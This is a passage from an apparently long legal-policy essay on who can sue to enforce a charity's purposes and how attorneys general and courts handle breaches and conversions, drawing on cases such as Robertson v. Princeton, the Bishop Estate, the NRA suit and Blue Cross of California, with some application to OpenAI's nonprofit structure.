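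In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, the appeal court let her sue. It relied heavily on the facts that her accountants had found the missing money and that the attorney general had learned only from her court papers that the hospital had closed its detoxification unit. Ellerin concluded that donors and the attorney general should both have standing, since their interests are related but distinct. A dissenting judge took the traditional view that once a gift is complete, the donor and his heirs have no interest in it unless he provided for its return.

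When the case settled in 2003, the hospital gave up the Smithers name, agreed to pay nearly $6 million to another nonprofit for a separate treatment center, and agreed to return the rest of the $15 million from the building to the endowment, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *N.Y. Hospital Settles Case Filed by Donor's Widow* (2003). The settlement secured far more than the attorney general had originally accepted.

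A donor who creates a trust, called a settlor, often has a stronger position. Under section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code, the settlor of a charitable trust, "among others", may sue to enforce it, which the older rule did not allow. But the section covers only trusts, and most people who give to charities make ordinary gifts, even when they attach conditions. The right may also end when the settlor dies. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court held that heirs could not sue over land their family had given for a hospital, even though the gift had created a charitable trust.

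Philanthropy Roundtable lists only Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina as having statutes that expressly let ordinary donors sue. North Carolina's is the broadest as written, because *Enforcement of charitable gift or trust* in the North Carolina General Statutes extends the right to "any other interested party". Elsewhere, the safest course for a donor is to have the gift agreement name another use for the money if the recipient does not follow the terms. A foundation did this when it gave UCLA $1 million for a chair in heart and chest surgery, and in 2005 a California court treated the gift as a contract and let the foundation sue.

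### Robertson v. Princeton

The dispute over the Robertson Foundation gives an idea of what such a suit costs. Marie Robertson gave $35 million in 1961 to create the foundation, whose purpose was to support a Princeton graduate program that prepared students for government service, especially in international affairs. Princeton appointed four of the foundation's seven directors, and the family appointed three.

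In July 2002 members of the family, including those three directors, sued Princeton. They objected to a plan for the university's investment company to manage the endowment, and argued that Princeton was neglecting the goal of training people for government and had spent the money on other things. They wanted to move the foundation to another institution. A New Jersey court held that they had standing because they were on the foundation's board, so the ruling did not extend standing to donors without a board seat.

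The Robertson v. Princeton suit lasted 76 months and ended in a settlement in December 2008, six weeks before the trial date. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) reports that the university handed over almost half a million pages of documents, the lawyers took more than 80 depositions, and finishing the case would have cost each side at least another $20 million.

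Most of the settlement money came from the charity. According to Ollwerther's *Robertson lawsuit settled*, the charity's funds covered $40 million of the family's legal costs and about $25 million of Princeton's that its insurer had not paid. The charity therefore spent roughly $65 million on legal costs, nearly twice the original gift, though the endowment had by then grown to at least $700 million. Another $50 million plus interest went to a new foundation that the family set up to prepare students for government service.

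Both sides said they were pleased. Princeton's lawyer said the terms came to at most a seventh of what the family had previously asked for, and William Robertson, the lead plaintiff, called the settlement "very, very worthy". Princeton seems to have done better on control, because the settlement dissolved the Robertson Foundation and moved its assets into a fund that Princeton alone runs for the same graduate program. The family therefore lost the board seats that had given it standing. No judge ruled on whether Princeton had departed from the purpose.

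### Special interests and relators

Someone who is neither a director nor a donor can sometimes sue by showing a "special interest" in the charity. Needing the charity's help, or admiring its work, is not enough. In the New York case *Alco Gravure*, the court let the plaintiffs sue because they belonged to a small, sharply defined group that a foundation had to favor when giving out money, and dissolving the foundation would have ended that preference.

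Larger groups are usually not allowed to sue. In 2022 a donor and several people connected with the University of Colorado claimed that its fundraising foundation had lost over $1 billion by overpaying investment advisers. One of them was also a former trustee of the foundation (Colorado Lawyer, *Herbst v. University of Colorado Foundation*, 2022). The court held that being a donor gave the donor no special interest, but that donors might be able to sue if they had reserved a right to enforce a condition or claimed that the charity had misled them into giving. California's courts likewise require a "special and definite interest" (California Court of Appeal, *Hardman v. Feinstein*, 1987).

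Two Yale alumni tried to establish standing by arguing that the university's charter was a contract made for their benefit. A trial court held that they were not beneficiaries in that sense and lacked standing, and they appealed, according to Steinmetz's *Contract Law Appellate Court Opinion*. A ChatGPT user who made the same argument about OpenAI's promise to benefit "all of humanity" would presumably have a harder time, because a university's alumni are at least a definite group.

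A relator is a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission, as in the old English "information". The relator normally does the work and pays for it, which helps when the attorney general is sympathetic but short of staff. An attorney general who disagrees can refuse permission. In *Holt* the attorney general refused to make the three trustees relators, and they could go ahead only because the court found they had their own standing. A few states also give local officials a role. North Carolina's statute includes the district attorney, and a county attorney in Virginia sued in 2015 to stop the closure of Sweet Briar College.

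### Time limits

A plaintiff with standing can still lose by suing too late. Statutes of limitations set a fixed period for filing suit, often only a few years, which may start when the wrong occurs or when the plaintiff should have discovered it. Judges can also reject a claim under the doctrine of laches if the plaintiff waited unreasonably and the delay harmed the defendant. Elon Musk lost rulings on both timing and standing in his suit against OpenAI.

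These rules are awkward for disputes over purpose because charities tend to move away from their purposes gradually, so it may be hard to say when the breach occurred. The Robertson plaintiffs tried to examine almost every spending decision the foundation had made in 47 years. A plaintiff may have too little to complain about early on, then run out of time while waiting for clearer proof.

Another problem with letting donors sue is that a restriction on a gift can remain in force after everyone who remembers the reason for it has died. A 2002 draft of a model law on charitable endowments would have let donors sue over large gifts, but only for 30 years after the last donation. The drafters later dropped the whole provision.

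Attorneys general often have more time to sue. Many American courts have applied the old English maxim that "no time runs against the king" to states that sue to protect public rights. They reason that the public should not lose its rights because an official was slow, and that a charity's future beneficiaries cannot be expected to keep track of filing deadlines. Some legislatures have instead set a long limit. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, under section 12596 of its Government Code. Waiting is still risky, because a judge will be reluctant to undo a sale or merger that other people have relied on for years.

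### California and Delaware compared

The table covers nonprofits, not PBCs. The California entries follow section 5142 and describe a charity incorporated in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a California court might apply Delaware's rules to a suit by one of the nonprofit's directors. The New Jersey court in *Robertson* faced a similar situation because the foundation was also a Delaware corporation.

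Delaware law is less clear. *Wier* describes the attorney general's power to sue as exclusive, but a 2005 statute lets the settlor of a charitable trust, or someone the settlor designates, sue as well. Philanthropy Roundtable found no Delaware statute that gives ordinary donors the same right.

Neither state lets employees sue over a charity's purpose simply because they work there, even though they may know more than the directors do. An engineer who found that managers had hidden the results of a safety test could sue only if she was also an officer and California's rules applied. Otherwise she would have to take her evidence to a director or the attorney general.

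| Claimant | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| Director | Yes, if in office when the suit begins | Unsettled; a New Jersey court allowed it in *Robertson* |
| Donor | Only with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or as a relator | Yes for the settlor of a charitable trust or the settlor's designee; otherwise only with a reserved right |
| Employee | Only if also an officer or director, or as a relator | Generally no |
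| User of the charity's services | Only with a special interest, which is rare, or as a relator | Generally no |
| Member of the public | Only as a relator | No |

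## Attorney-general suits against charity leaders

An attorney general who thinks a charity's leaders have broken their duties generally cannot fine or dismiss them directly. The attorney general has to persuade the leaders to accept a remedy, or persuade a judge to order one.

### From complaint to remedy

A case often begins with a complaint or a press report. The Bishop Estate case in Hawaii began with an essay, "Broken Trust", that criticized the large charity's trustees and called on the attorney general to investigate, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Misplaced Trust*. A charity's own paperwork can also provide evidence. New York charities file a yearly report with the attorney general, and an officer certifies under penalty of perjury that it is true. The attorney general can prove that such a report was false without arguing about the charity's purpose.

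The attorney general then asks for documents and testimony, using subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) if necessary. This can be slow and expensive. The essay alleged that the Hawaiian trustees were spending charitable money on lawyers to fight the subpoenas and were intimidating employees who might talk. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group incorporated in New York, tried to withhold its outside lawyer's report on spending charged to a corporate credit card. A state appeals court ruled in *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am., Inc* (Scarpulla, 2023) that the NRA had to hand the report over because it had objected too late and had also shown the report to its auditor.

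Some leaders settle at this stage. Scarpulla noted that other charities under investigation in New York had agreed to overhaul their leadership, and the attorney general had not tried to dissolve them. If negotiations fail, the attorney general sues, and the defendants usually ask a judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a remedy. At trial, the attorney general has to prove that the allegations are more likely true than not. In the NRA case, a jury decided whether the leaders had broken their duties and what this had cost, and the judge decided on the non-monetary remedies.

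The table gives New York's rules because most of the recent cases below come from that state. *People v VDARE Found., Inc* (Kraus, 2026) quotes several of the statutes, and the NRA rulings supply most of the rest.

| Remedy | What the attorney general must show in New York |
|---|---|
| Repayment | A leader's neglect or other breach of duty caused the charity to lose or waste assets |
| Undoing a deal with an insider | The deal broke the statute, or was unreasonable or against the charity's interests when approved; a leader who acted willfully may owe up to double the improper benefit |
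| Removal | Cause, which a jury may decide |
| Ban on serving | Serious misconduct; a leader who resigns first can still be banned if he might return |
| Outside monitor | Left to the judge, who weighs the likely benefit against the cost and disruption |
| Dissolution | Grave and continuing abuse that harms the public, or proof that the charity is a sham; the judge may still refuse |
| Transfer of assets | Usually follows dissolution; the money goes to other charities that the court approves |

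Repayment normally goes to the charity, which the law treats as the victim. If the charity's current leaders are friends of the person who owes the money, a judge may insist on approving any settlement between them.

### Sibley Hospital

*Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes*, known as the Sibley Hospital case, was a class action by patients, not an attorney general's suit. It is relevant because it concerned directors who neglected their duties without profiting from the neglect.

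Two trustees, the administrator and the treasurer, ran Sibley Memorial Hospital, a charity in Washington, D.C., almost entirely by themselves from the early 1950s until the administrator died in 1968. The board created a finance committee and an investment committee in 1960, but neither met until 1971. The treasurer kept much of the hospital's money in accounts that paid little or no interest. In 1971 more than a third of the nearly $4 million available for investment was in checking accounts. Most of the money was in banks and savings associations where some of Sibley's trustees also held positions.

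The patients accused five trustees of conspiring to enrich those institutions. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries*, Gesell (1974) found no conspiracy. The trustees had approved whatever the treasurer recommended and rarely read the audits closely. Several testified that he had treated their suggestions as "interference".

Gesell held that all five had breached their duties anyway. He applied the standard for company directors, who are often liable only for gross negligence, while trustees are liable for simple negligence. Company directors must still supervise the people they delegate to. Gesell ruled that a hospital director is at fault if he sits on a financial committee and does not supervise those who make the daily decisions, lets the hospital deal with a business he is connected to without disclosing the connection, takes part in a decision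 to deal with such a business, or otherwise fails to act honestly, in good faith and with reasonable care.

The patients wanted the trustees removed and made to pay damages. Gesell had ruled out damages in an earlier order, and he refused to remove the trustees because he considered it "unduly harsh". The five were a small minority of a board that was equally to blame, the people most responsible for the lax handling of funds had died or lost their jobs, and nobody had committed fraud or profited personally. The hospital had also provided good care at low cost. He ordered the board to adopt a written investment policy and every new trustee to read his opinion. The treasurer had to report all business with trustees' banks before every board meeting for five years.

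### The Bishop Estate

The Bishop Estate, Hawaii's wealthiest charity, supported the Kamehameha Schools, which educate children of native Hawaiian descent, and paid its five trustees $1 million a year each, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) reported. The justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court chose the trustees while acting as private citizens, then decided cases in which those trustees were parties, according to the newspaper's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006).

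After "Broken Trust" appeared in 1997, Hawaii Attorney General Margery Bronster investigated the Bishop Estate, and in 1998 she asked the probate court, which supervises estates, to remove all five trustees. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate* (1998) reports that she accused them of mingling their own interests with those of the schools, draining the trust's assets and obstructing her inquiries. In late April 1999, a judge was still hearing a five-week trial on whether to remove trustees temporarily, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999).

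The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, acted before the attorney general's suit was resolved. It had been auditing the estate for several years, and in January 1999 it sent the estate notices of proposed tax adjustments, many of which concerned the trustees' decisions. The court found that the trustees had a conflict of interest over the audit and appointed a special panel to handle it. In April the IRS told the panel that it would negotiate only if all five trustees resigned or were removed, and that otherwise it would move to revoke the estate's tax exemption. The interim trustees estimated that losing the exemption would have cost $750 million, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Preserving estate's tax-exempt status* (1999).

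On May 7 a second judge, Kevin Chang, temporarily removed four trustees and accepted the interim resignation of the fifth, Oswald Stender. Chang (1999), in *Order Regarding Order to Show Cause Regarding Special Purpose Trustees' Report*, gave two reasons for the removals, without deciding whether the trustees had mismanaged the estate. The four had breached their duty by failing to step aside when their remaining in office put the tax exemption at risk, and they had knowingly broken a court order. In October 1998 the trustees had agreed with the attorney general and a court-appointed master, who had made recommendations on the estate's annual accounts, to adopt a new management system under a chief executive within 180 days. They missed the deadline. The day before the hearing, the four voted to offer the job on an interim basis to someone not on their own search firm's list.

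The last two trustees stopped fighting their dismissal in December 1999 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Kamehameha Schools Faces $165-Million Tax Bill*, 2000). The estate agreed to pay the IRS more than $9 million and to accept five years of unusually close oversight (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Bishop Estate to Pay IRS $9-Million but Retain Its Tax-Exempt Status*, 1999). The attorney general's claims for money continued into 2000. Greene's *Insurer to Pay $25-Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii* (2000) describes a settlement under which the charity's insurer, not the former trustees, would pay.

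It is hard to say how the case would have ended without the IRS. Bronster might have won at trial, but the threat to the tax exemption let Chang act within weeks, without first deciding who was right about years of disputed transactions. The order the trustees broke came from the master's recommendations on the accounts, not from Bronster's suit to remove them, although she was a party to the agreement behind the order.

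### The Trump Foundation

New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation and its directors, Donald Trump and three of his children, in June 2018. According to Nonprofit Issues, the suit alleged that Trump had repeatedly used the foundation's money for personal, business and political purposes.

The largest sum was the $2,823,000 the foundation received from a televised Iowa fundraiser for veterans in January 2016, during Trump's first presidential campaign. Trump later admitted in a settlement that his campaign had organized the event and decided which charities would get the money, how much each would get, and when.

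The parties settled most of the case. In December 2018 the foundation agreed to dissolve under court supervision, and in October 2019 the two sides agreed to divide its remaining $1.78 million equally among eight charities. Trump agreed to repay $11,525 that the foundation had spent on auction items. The three children took training in directors' duties and were dismissed from the case. Trump also accepted conditions on any future role as an officer or director of a New York charity. For example, most of the charity's board would have to be independent of him, and the charity could not do business with him or his family.

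The parties left the judge to decide what Trump owed for the fundraiser. In the November 2019 decision *People of the State of New York v. Donald Trump* (FindLaw), trial judge Saliann Scarpulla found that he had breached his duty by letting the campaign control the money and using it to help his candidacy. She ordered him to pay $2 million to the eight charities. The attorney general had asked for the full $2.8 million, but Scarpulla reduced it because all the money had reached veterans' charities. She also refused to add a penalty of twice the damages because Trump had already accepted conditions meant to prevent a repeat.

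The award is unusual because the intended beneficiaries got their money. The breach lay in who controlled the gifts and the political benefit he gained from them.

### The National Rifle Association

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the NRA and four current or former executives in August 2020. Her main target was Wayne LaPierre, who had run the organization since the early 1990s. She alleged that the NRA had spent over $1 million in four years on private flights that LaPierre was not on, including one that cost more than $26,000 and took his niece and her daughter from Dallas to Orlando. She also alleged payments to insiders, retaliation against whistleblowers and false annual reports. James asked the court to dissolve the NRA, remove executives and make them repay the money.

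In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas, while announcing that its finances were the strongest in years. LaPierre had not told most of the board or the NRA's general counsel about the filing. The bankruptcy court dismissed the case that May because the NRA had filed in bad faith, to escape the New York suit.

Judge Joel Cohen dismissed the claims seeking to dissolve the NRA in March 2022. His ruling, in FindLaw's *People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association*, relies on a line of cases going back to 1890, when New York dissolved a sugar company for joining a monopoly. These cases require the state to show an injury to the public. They include one against a company that lured people with advertisements for floor-waxing jobs and then sold them overpriced machines, and another against a supposed breast cancer charity that had no part in breast cancer research.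 The NRA's alleged victims, by contrast, were the NRA itself and its members and donors, and the court could protect them by removing the executives and recovering the money. Cohen also worried that dissolution could restrict the free speech of millions of members.

It is somewhat odd to call this harm private, since an attorney general sues over a charity's assets because they are meant for the public. The better explanation may be that the NRA still did a great deal of real work for its members. In March 2026, Kraus let a claim for dissolution go ahead against VDARE, a much smaller nonprofit that had published a website opposed to immigration. The attorney general alleges that VDARE bought a castle for $1.4 million, transferred it to entities that its founder and his wife controlled, and then paid rent on it. Kraus accepted that the harm to the public was less than in the older cases, but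 held that these facts, if proved, would make the charity a sham.

The NRA had also argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2022) that the business judgment rule protected its board's decisions, but Cohen let most of the other claims continue. In February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had violated his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million, of which he had repaid about $1 million. The jury also found cause to remove him, though he had announced his resignation just before the trial.

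James then asked for an independent monitor to oversee the NRA's finances and, according to Fortune (2024), a ban on LaPierre leading or raising funds for any charity that operates in New York. Cohen refused the monitor in July 2024 because he thought it would be "time-consuming, disruptive" and expensive without enough benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge declines to appoint monitor for NRA but hands former CEO Wayne* (2024). Bearing Arms' *LaPierre says appointing monitor over NRA would be knife in the heart* (2024) reports that he also feared "speech-chilling government intrusion". He banned LaPierre for ten years, but only from leading the NRA and entities it directly controls. The Trace reports that he criticized the NRA's "stunning lack of accountability" and wanted the parties to negotiate further reforms.

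LaPierre appealed and lost in June 2026. He argued that the statute, which lets a court make an officer "account for" his conduct, only required him to explain himself. In *People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association* (2026), the New York Appellate Division, First Department, held that it also covers paying for the harm, and upheld the order to repay more than $4.3 million plus interest. The court upheld the ban too, despite his resignation, because he had implied that he might come back if his health improved.

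### Do courts act only against self-dealing?

These cases suggest that courts act readily when leaders benefit themselves, waste the charity's money or file false reports, but seldom when the claim is that honest leaders pursued the mission badly. Two New York defendants had to pay, and both had benefited personally. The Sibley trustees had not, and they kept their seats and paid no damages. But these are only a handful of well-known cases, and some decisions do not fit the pattern.

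Some directors have had to pay for losses caused by honest inaction. In a 1970 California case, a charitable foundation lost investment income because its directors quarreled and became deadlocked. The court held them personally liable. According to LexPlug's *Lynch v. John M. Redfield Foundation*, good faith was no defense to negligence, and each director could be made to pay the whole loss. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts found that the city of Quincy had breached its duties as trustee of a fund that John Adams began in 1822 and that supported a girls' school. Nonprofit Issues' *Trustee for Charity Must Invest Income-Only Fund for Growth* explains that the city had kept almost all the money in bonds and similar investments for more than 50 years, so the income had not kept up with inflation. The school brought that suit, not the attorney general.

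In *Johnson v. Johnson* (Justia), New Jersey's attorney general argued that a foundation trustee should lose control of investments because he had no professional training, even if he had not been negligent. This was only the attorney general's position, but it shows that attorneys general sometimes act against charity leaders without evidence of greed.

All of these disputes were about investments, where a court can compare the charity's returns with what a prudent investor would have earned. Courts have no similar benchmark for whether a charity has cured enough disease or made AI safe enough.

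Honest boards have also lost in court when they abandoned their charity's purpose altogether, as in *Queen of Angels* and the osteopathic college case. The courts in those cases only had to decide whether the new activity was the one in the founding document, not how well anyone had pursued a mission.

Good faith does not protect leaders who abandon the charity's purpose or leave its money idle, but none of these decisions penalizes leaders who stayed within the purpose and chose a poor strategy. This may be partly because attorneys general pick cases they can prove. If they don't sue over poor strategy, the lack of successful suits does not show that every such suit would fail.

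### The objection that these suits are political

Most state attorneys general are elected, and they choose which charities to investigate. While running for New York attorney general, Letitia James promised to "take down the NRA" and allegedly called it a "terrorist organization" and a "criminal enterprise". When she later sued the NRA, it countersued, claiming that she was retaliating against it for protected speech. It also claimed that she had singled it out by seeking to dissolve it when she had not sought to dissolve other charities with similar problems.

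The appeals court rejected both claims in 2023. On the retaliation claim, the NRA argued that if hostility was a substantial reason for the suit, James had to prove that she would have sued anyway. Scarpulla, by then an appeals judge, instead applied a rule from criminal cases, under which the claim fails if the official had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to act. James clearly had probable cause, because the press had reported misconduct before she began investigating and her investigation had found ample evidence of it. Scarpulla added that James's campaign statements were themselves protected speech, and that even real hostility toward the NRA would not have changed the result.

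The claim of selective enforcement failed because the NRA had not shown that the other charities were in the same position. Those charities had agreed to change their leaders, while the NRA had kept many of the accused executives in prominent posts.

This answer protects a charity from a suit with no basis, but an attorney general who has evidence against two charities can still pursue the one whose politics she dislikes. In practice, the stronger protection came when Cohen considered remedies. He refused to order dissolution or a monitor, both of which would have affected the NRA itself, partly to protect its political speech. The remedies that survived the appeal applied to LaPierre personally, and he can still be a member, speak in public and help raise funds.

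### Growth ahead of the mission

Suppose the chief executive of a charity that develops AI moves most of its staff from safety research to selling products. Independent directors approve the change, and she earns an ordinary salary. A former employee complains to the attorney general that the chief executive has put growth ahead of the mission.

On the record above, this would be a weak complaint. There is no insider deal for a court to undo. Repayment requires a loss, and the charity may be richer than before. She can say that the sales pay for the mission, and if the directors were informed and had no conflicts, the business judgment rule would protect their decision. The suit would also be easier to attack as politically motivated, because a disagreement about strategy is weaker evidence of probable cause than receipts for private flights.

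Dissolution is the only remedy that depends on harm to the public, and recklessly releasing a dangerous model could harm the public far more than anything the NRA's executives did. But Cohen's ruling suggests that a judge would first ask whether replacing the leaders was enough. OpenAI's nonprofit would also be subject to Delaware or California law, not New York's.

The complaint would become much stronger if the employee had evidence of one of the following:

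- **A hidden benefit.** It need not be cash taken from the charity, since Trump's was help with a campaign. A stake in a company that sells to the charity would do, which is one reason why allegations of conflicts of interest at OpenAI matter.
- **A failure to supervise.** If a board's safety committee never met, or its members did not read the test results, the directors would be in much the same position as Sibley's trustees.
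- **A false statement.** If the charity told a regulator that it had completed safety tests when it had not, the attorney general could prove that from documents.
- **A broken agreement.** The Bishop trustees lost their posts partly because they missed a deadline that they had themselves accepted. A written promise to an attorney general about safety procedures could be used in a similar way, particularly if a court had made it an order.

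Even then, if nobody had profited, Sibley is the closest precedent for the remedy. A judge who followed it would probably leave the chief executive and directors in office, order the board to adopt a written policy on how it weighs safety against growth, and require regular reports on whether the company was complying with that policy.

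## Court and regulator review of conversions, sales and closures

A charity that sells its main asset, converts to a for-profit company or closes down usually has to tell the attorney general, and it may need approval from a court or regulator. Such a deal is easier to review than gradual change because it happens on a specific date and has a price. A charity can put growth ahead of its mission gradually, without any single decision that looks like a breach.

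The need for approval also changes who bears the burden of proof. New York's attorney general had to prove that the NRA's leaders had broken their duties. But a New York charity that wants to sell all or nearly all of its assets has to satisfy a judge that the sale is fair and promotes its purposes, so if the evidence is weak, the charity loses. Fried (1999) explained in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* that this rule exists because the court's approval replaces the shareholder vote that an ordinary company would hold.

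### How a review works

The charity first notifies the attorney general or another regulator, such as the state's insurance commissioner. Early notice matters because a judge who disapproves of a hospital's sale can do little if the hospital has already closed. Before Nebraska passed a law on such deals, its attorney general might not have reviewed one until after the sale, according to Relias Media's *Who's minding the store*. With enough warning, a court can halt a deal while reviewing it, as a Pennsylvania court did in 2002 when the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company planned to sell the company.

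Someone then has to work out what the charity is worth. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, studied 14 hospitals that sold themselves to for-profit companies or formed joint ventures with them between 1993 and 1996. GAO's *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997) describes the usual method, which is to multiply a hospital's yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation by a number, commonly six. At that multiple, a hospital that earned $10 million would be worth about $60 million. Riskier hospitals get a lower multiple. The method is little help with a company that has no earnings, such as OpenAI when the attorneys general reviewed its restructuring in 2025.

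Competing bids are another guide to value, and about half of the 14 hospitals received more than one. A board does not have to take the highest bid. The Retreat Hospital in Virginia accepted a bid that was $3 million lower because the higher bidder did not seem able to make up for the hospital's weaknesses.

Terms that discourage rival bidders are more suspicious. When Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, a nonprofit insurer, planned to join a company called Anthem, it agreed to pay Anthem $6 million if it backed out, plus half of any extra money a higher bidder paid. Consumer Reports' *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) recounts that another insurer, WellPoint, offered $111 million more than Anthem but withdrew when the Colorado insurer would not say whether it would enforce those terms. The state's insurance commissioner approved the sale to Anthem anyway.

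The reviewer decides whether a sale promotes the charity's purpose by looking at what the charity will do with the proceeds. The buyer's plans do not count, even if they are worthy.

The parties often agree on conditions too. Twelve of the 14 hospitals GAO reviewed obtained promises from the buyer, for example to keep treating poor patients on the same terms or to keep the emergency room open. Some promises lasted only three years. The boards of the new for-profit hospitals were usually responsible for enforcing them, although those boards also answered to stockholders and had a reason to cut care that lost money.

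The proceeds must stay in charity, and they usually go to a foundation with a similar purpose, much as under cy pres. The 14 deals produced about $930 million after costs. In 12 of them the money went to foundations, most of which focused on health. One foundation spent its share on an aerospace program and a center for arts, education and technology, among other projects. In another case, the attorney general blocked a use of the money that would have benefited the new for-profit hospital.

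### Blue Cross of California

An estimated 192 of the more than 5,000 nonprofit hospitals in the United States became for-profit between 1990 and 1996 because they faced growing competition and wanted capital. Many of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, most of which had started as nonprofits, tried to convert for similar reasons. The most money was at stake in California.

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. An offering of WellPoint shares brought Blue Cross $517 million, according to the company profile *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. A California nonprofit that converted to a for-profit normally had to give the full value of its assets to charity, but Blue Cross itself had remained a nonprofit. State regulators approved the deal without requiring Blue Cross to give anything to charity.

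In 1994 California's Department of Corporations decided that the Blue Cross deal had failed to protect the charitable assets (Consumer Reports, 2013). Blue Cross offered $100 million, but it needed the approval of the commissioner, Gary Mendoza. He refused because the offer was far below the value the company had built up as a nonprofit, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. The department hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on setting up the foundations that would receive the money.

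By February 1996 the regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80% stake in WellPoint to charity (Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996)). Blue Cross eventually gave more than $3.2 billion in cash and shares, about 32 times its first offer. WellPoint's shares traded on the stock market, so anyone could estimate what the stake was worth. This helped Mendoza.

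The money went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Both still fund work on health care in the state, and the Endowment has more than $3 billion in assets. The insurance business remained for-profit. WellPoint merged with Anthem in 2004, and the combined company is now called Elevance Health.

Consumer Reports followed similar disputes in other states. The amounts varied widely, partly because the insurers differed in size and partly because some regulators raised the issue only after approving a deal.

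| State | Starting position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California | No payment, then an offer of $100 million | More than $3.2 billion |
| Colorado | Anthem offered at least $100 million | $155 million, after another insurer bid |
| Georgia | Regulators approved the conversion without considering any duty to charity | $124 million, after nine consumer groups sued and the company's sale price rose |
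| Kansas | The insurer asked a court to rule that it owed nothing to charity | $75 million, in a settlement |
| Kentucky | Regulators approved a merger without considering any duty to charity | $45 million, after the attorney general sued |
| Texas | The attorney general argued that the insurer was a charity, and the courts disagreed | $10 million over five years for children's health insurance |

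The Texas case depended on whether the insurer had ever been a charity. Weeks after an appeals court ruled in 2003 that it had not, the attorney general found a company history that the insurer had commissioned and published. The book described how the insurer had asked for and received charitable donations, but the court refused to reconsider its ruling.

### The conversion statutes

None of the six states in GAO's study had a law specifically about hospital conversions when its hospitals converted. By August 1997, 24 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on conversions. Isenberg's *Structuring Health Insurance Markets* cited a 1998 comparison of hospital laws in 14 states. All 14 required the parties to notify the state, 12 required a public hearing, 11 had provisions on the community's needs or access to care, and 10 required approval from the attorney general or a state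 agency.

Nebraska's law goes further than most because it also lets the health department revoke the new owner's license after the sale if the owner does not keep its commitments to the community. Two Nebraska hospitals went through the review and then rejected their buyers, so a review can lead a board to turn down a sale even when the state does not veto it.

Maryland made its law stricter in 2002, while an application was pending. The legislature required the applicant to prove that a conversion was in the public interest, required the buyer to pay the foundation in cash, and restricted payments to executives.

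### Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat

New York did not allow nonprofit hospitals to become for-profit, but its general law on charities' assets covered hospital sales. The Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital, founded in 1869, was one of the country's leading specialty hospitals. Its certificate committed it to running a hospital and a school for postgraduate training. In January 1999, when the hospital was expecting losses, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center unexpectedly offered to buy it.

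The board hired an investment bank to advise it for $100,000 plus 1% of the value of any deal that closed. Two directors did not know about the percentage fee. The bank advised that the hospital's business was worth nothing but its land was valuable. On February 22 the board voted to sell. In May it accepted $41 million from Sloan Kettering, which wanted a breast cancer center, and a developer, who wanted to build apartments. An appraiser had valued the property at $46 million to $55 million.

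The board planned to spend the money on clinics in poorer parts of the city. It called this a return to the hospital's original mission, but the idea first appears in the minutes two months after the vote to sell. Nobody had studied whether the clinics were needed or would work. When the state health department asked for a business plan in July, the hospital hired consultants to support the decision it had already made.

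Two other hospital groups offered to keep the hospital open. Continuum Health Partners offered to cover all the hospital's losses for five years and invest up to $15 million if the directors resigned. Lenox Hill Hospital offered at least $3 million a year for ten years. The bank's representative gave the board incomplete or misleading accounts of both offers. He also canceled a meeting with Continuum when he learned that the attorney general's staff would be there.

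Fried refused to approve the sale because it failed both parts of New York's test. The price of the land might have been fair, but the board had ignored the value of the working hospital and its name. The sale also did not promote the hospital's purposes. Fried relied on the disputed duty of obedience to hold that leaving a charity's central mission should be a "carefully chosen option of last resort". The board should have decided whether the hospital could survive before deciding to sell, but it decided to sell first and then found a new mission for the money.

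The bank's fee meant the board could not be confident that the bank's advice was disinterested, and the board had never discussed this problem. That was enough for Fried, who did not have to find that the fee had distorted the advice.

The hospital almost went to court too late for the review to matter. It ended its training programs in June and applied to the health department for permission to close, but did not ask for the court's approval until September. Fried observed that if everything had gone to plan, the hospital would have shut before he ruled.

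After the ruling, the hospital had to consider about half a dozen interested parties in light of its mission, according to Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000). It joined Lenox Hill in 2000 and went on treating patients. The would-be buyers sued for their expenses under a clause that promised the developer up to $800,000 if the court refused the sale. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held in *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp* (2004) that a judge who refuses a sale must also decide whether such a clause is fair and serves the charity's purpose. Otherwise the charity could still lose money on a deal the court had rejected.

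### CareFirst

Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, used similar reasoning in a much larger case. CareFirst, a nonprofit Blue Cross insurer, applied in January 2002 to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, which offered $1.37 billion. The articles of incorporation of CareFirst's Maryland company required that company to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense".

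The board's minutes and presentations never mentioned that mission, according to Larsen's report for the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003). CareFirst had ruled out a merger with Highmark, a Pennsylvania insurer, because Highmark was still a nonprofit. CareFirst also had not examined how several nonprofit insurers in Pennsylvania stayed profitable while subsidizing coverage for people whom other companies avoided. Its chairman testified that he considered the company "not really nonprofit".

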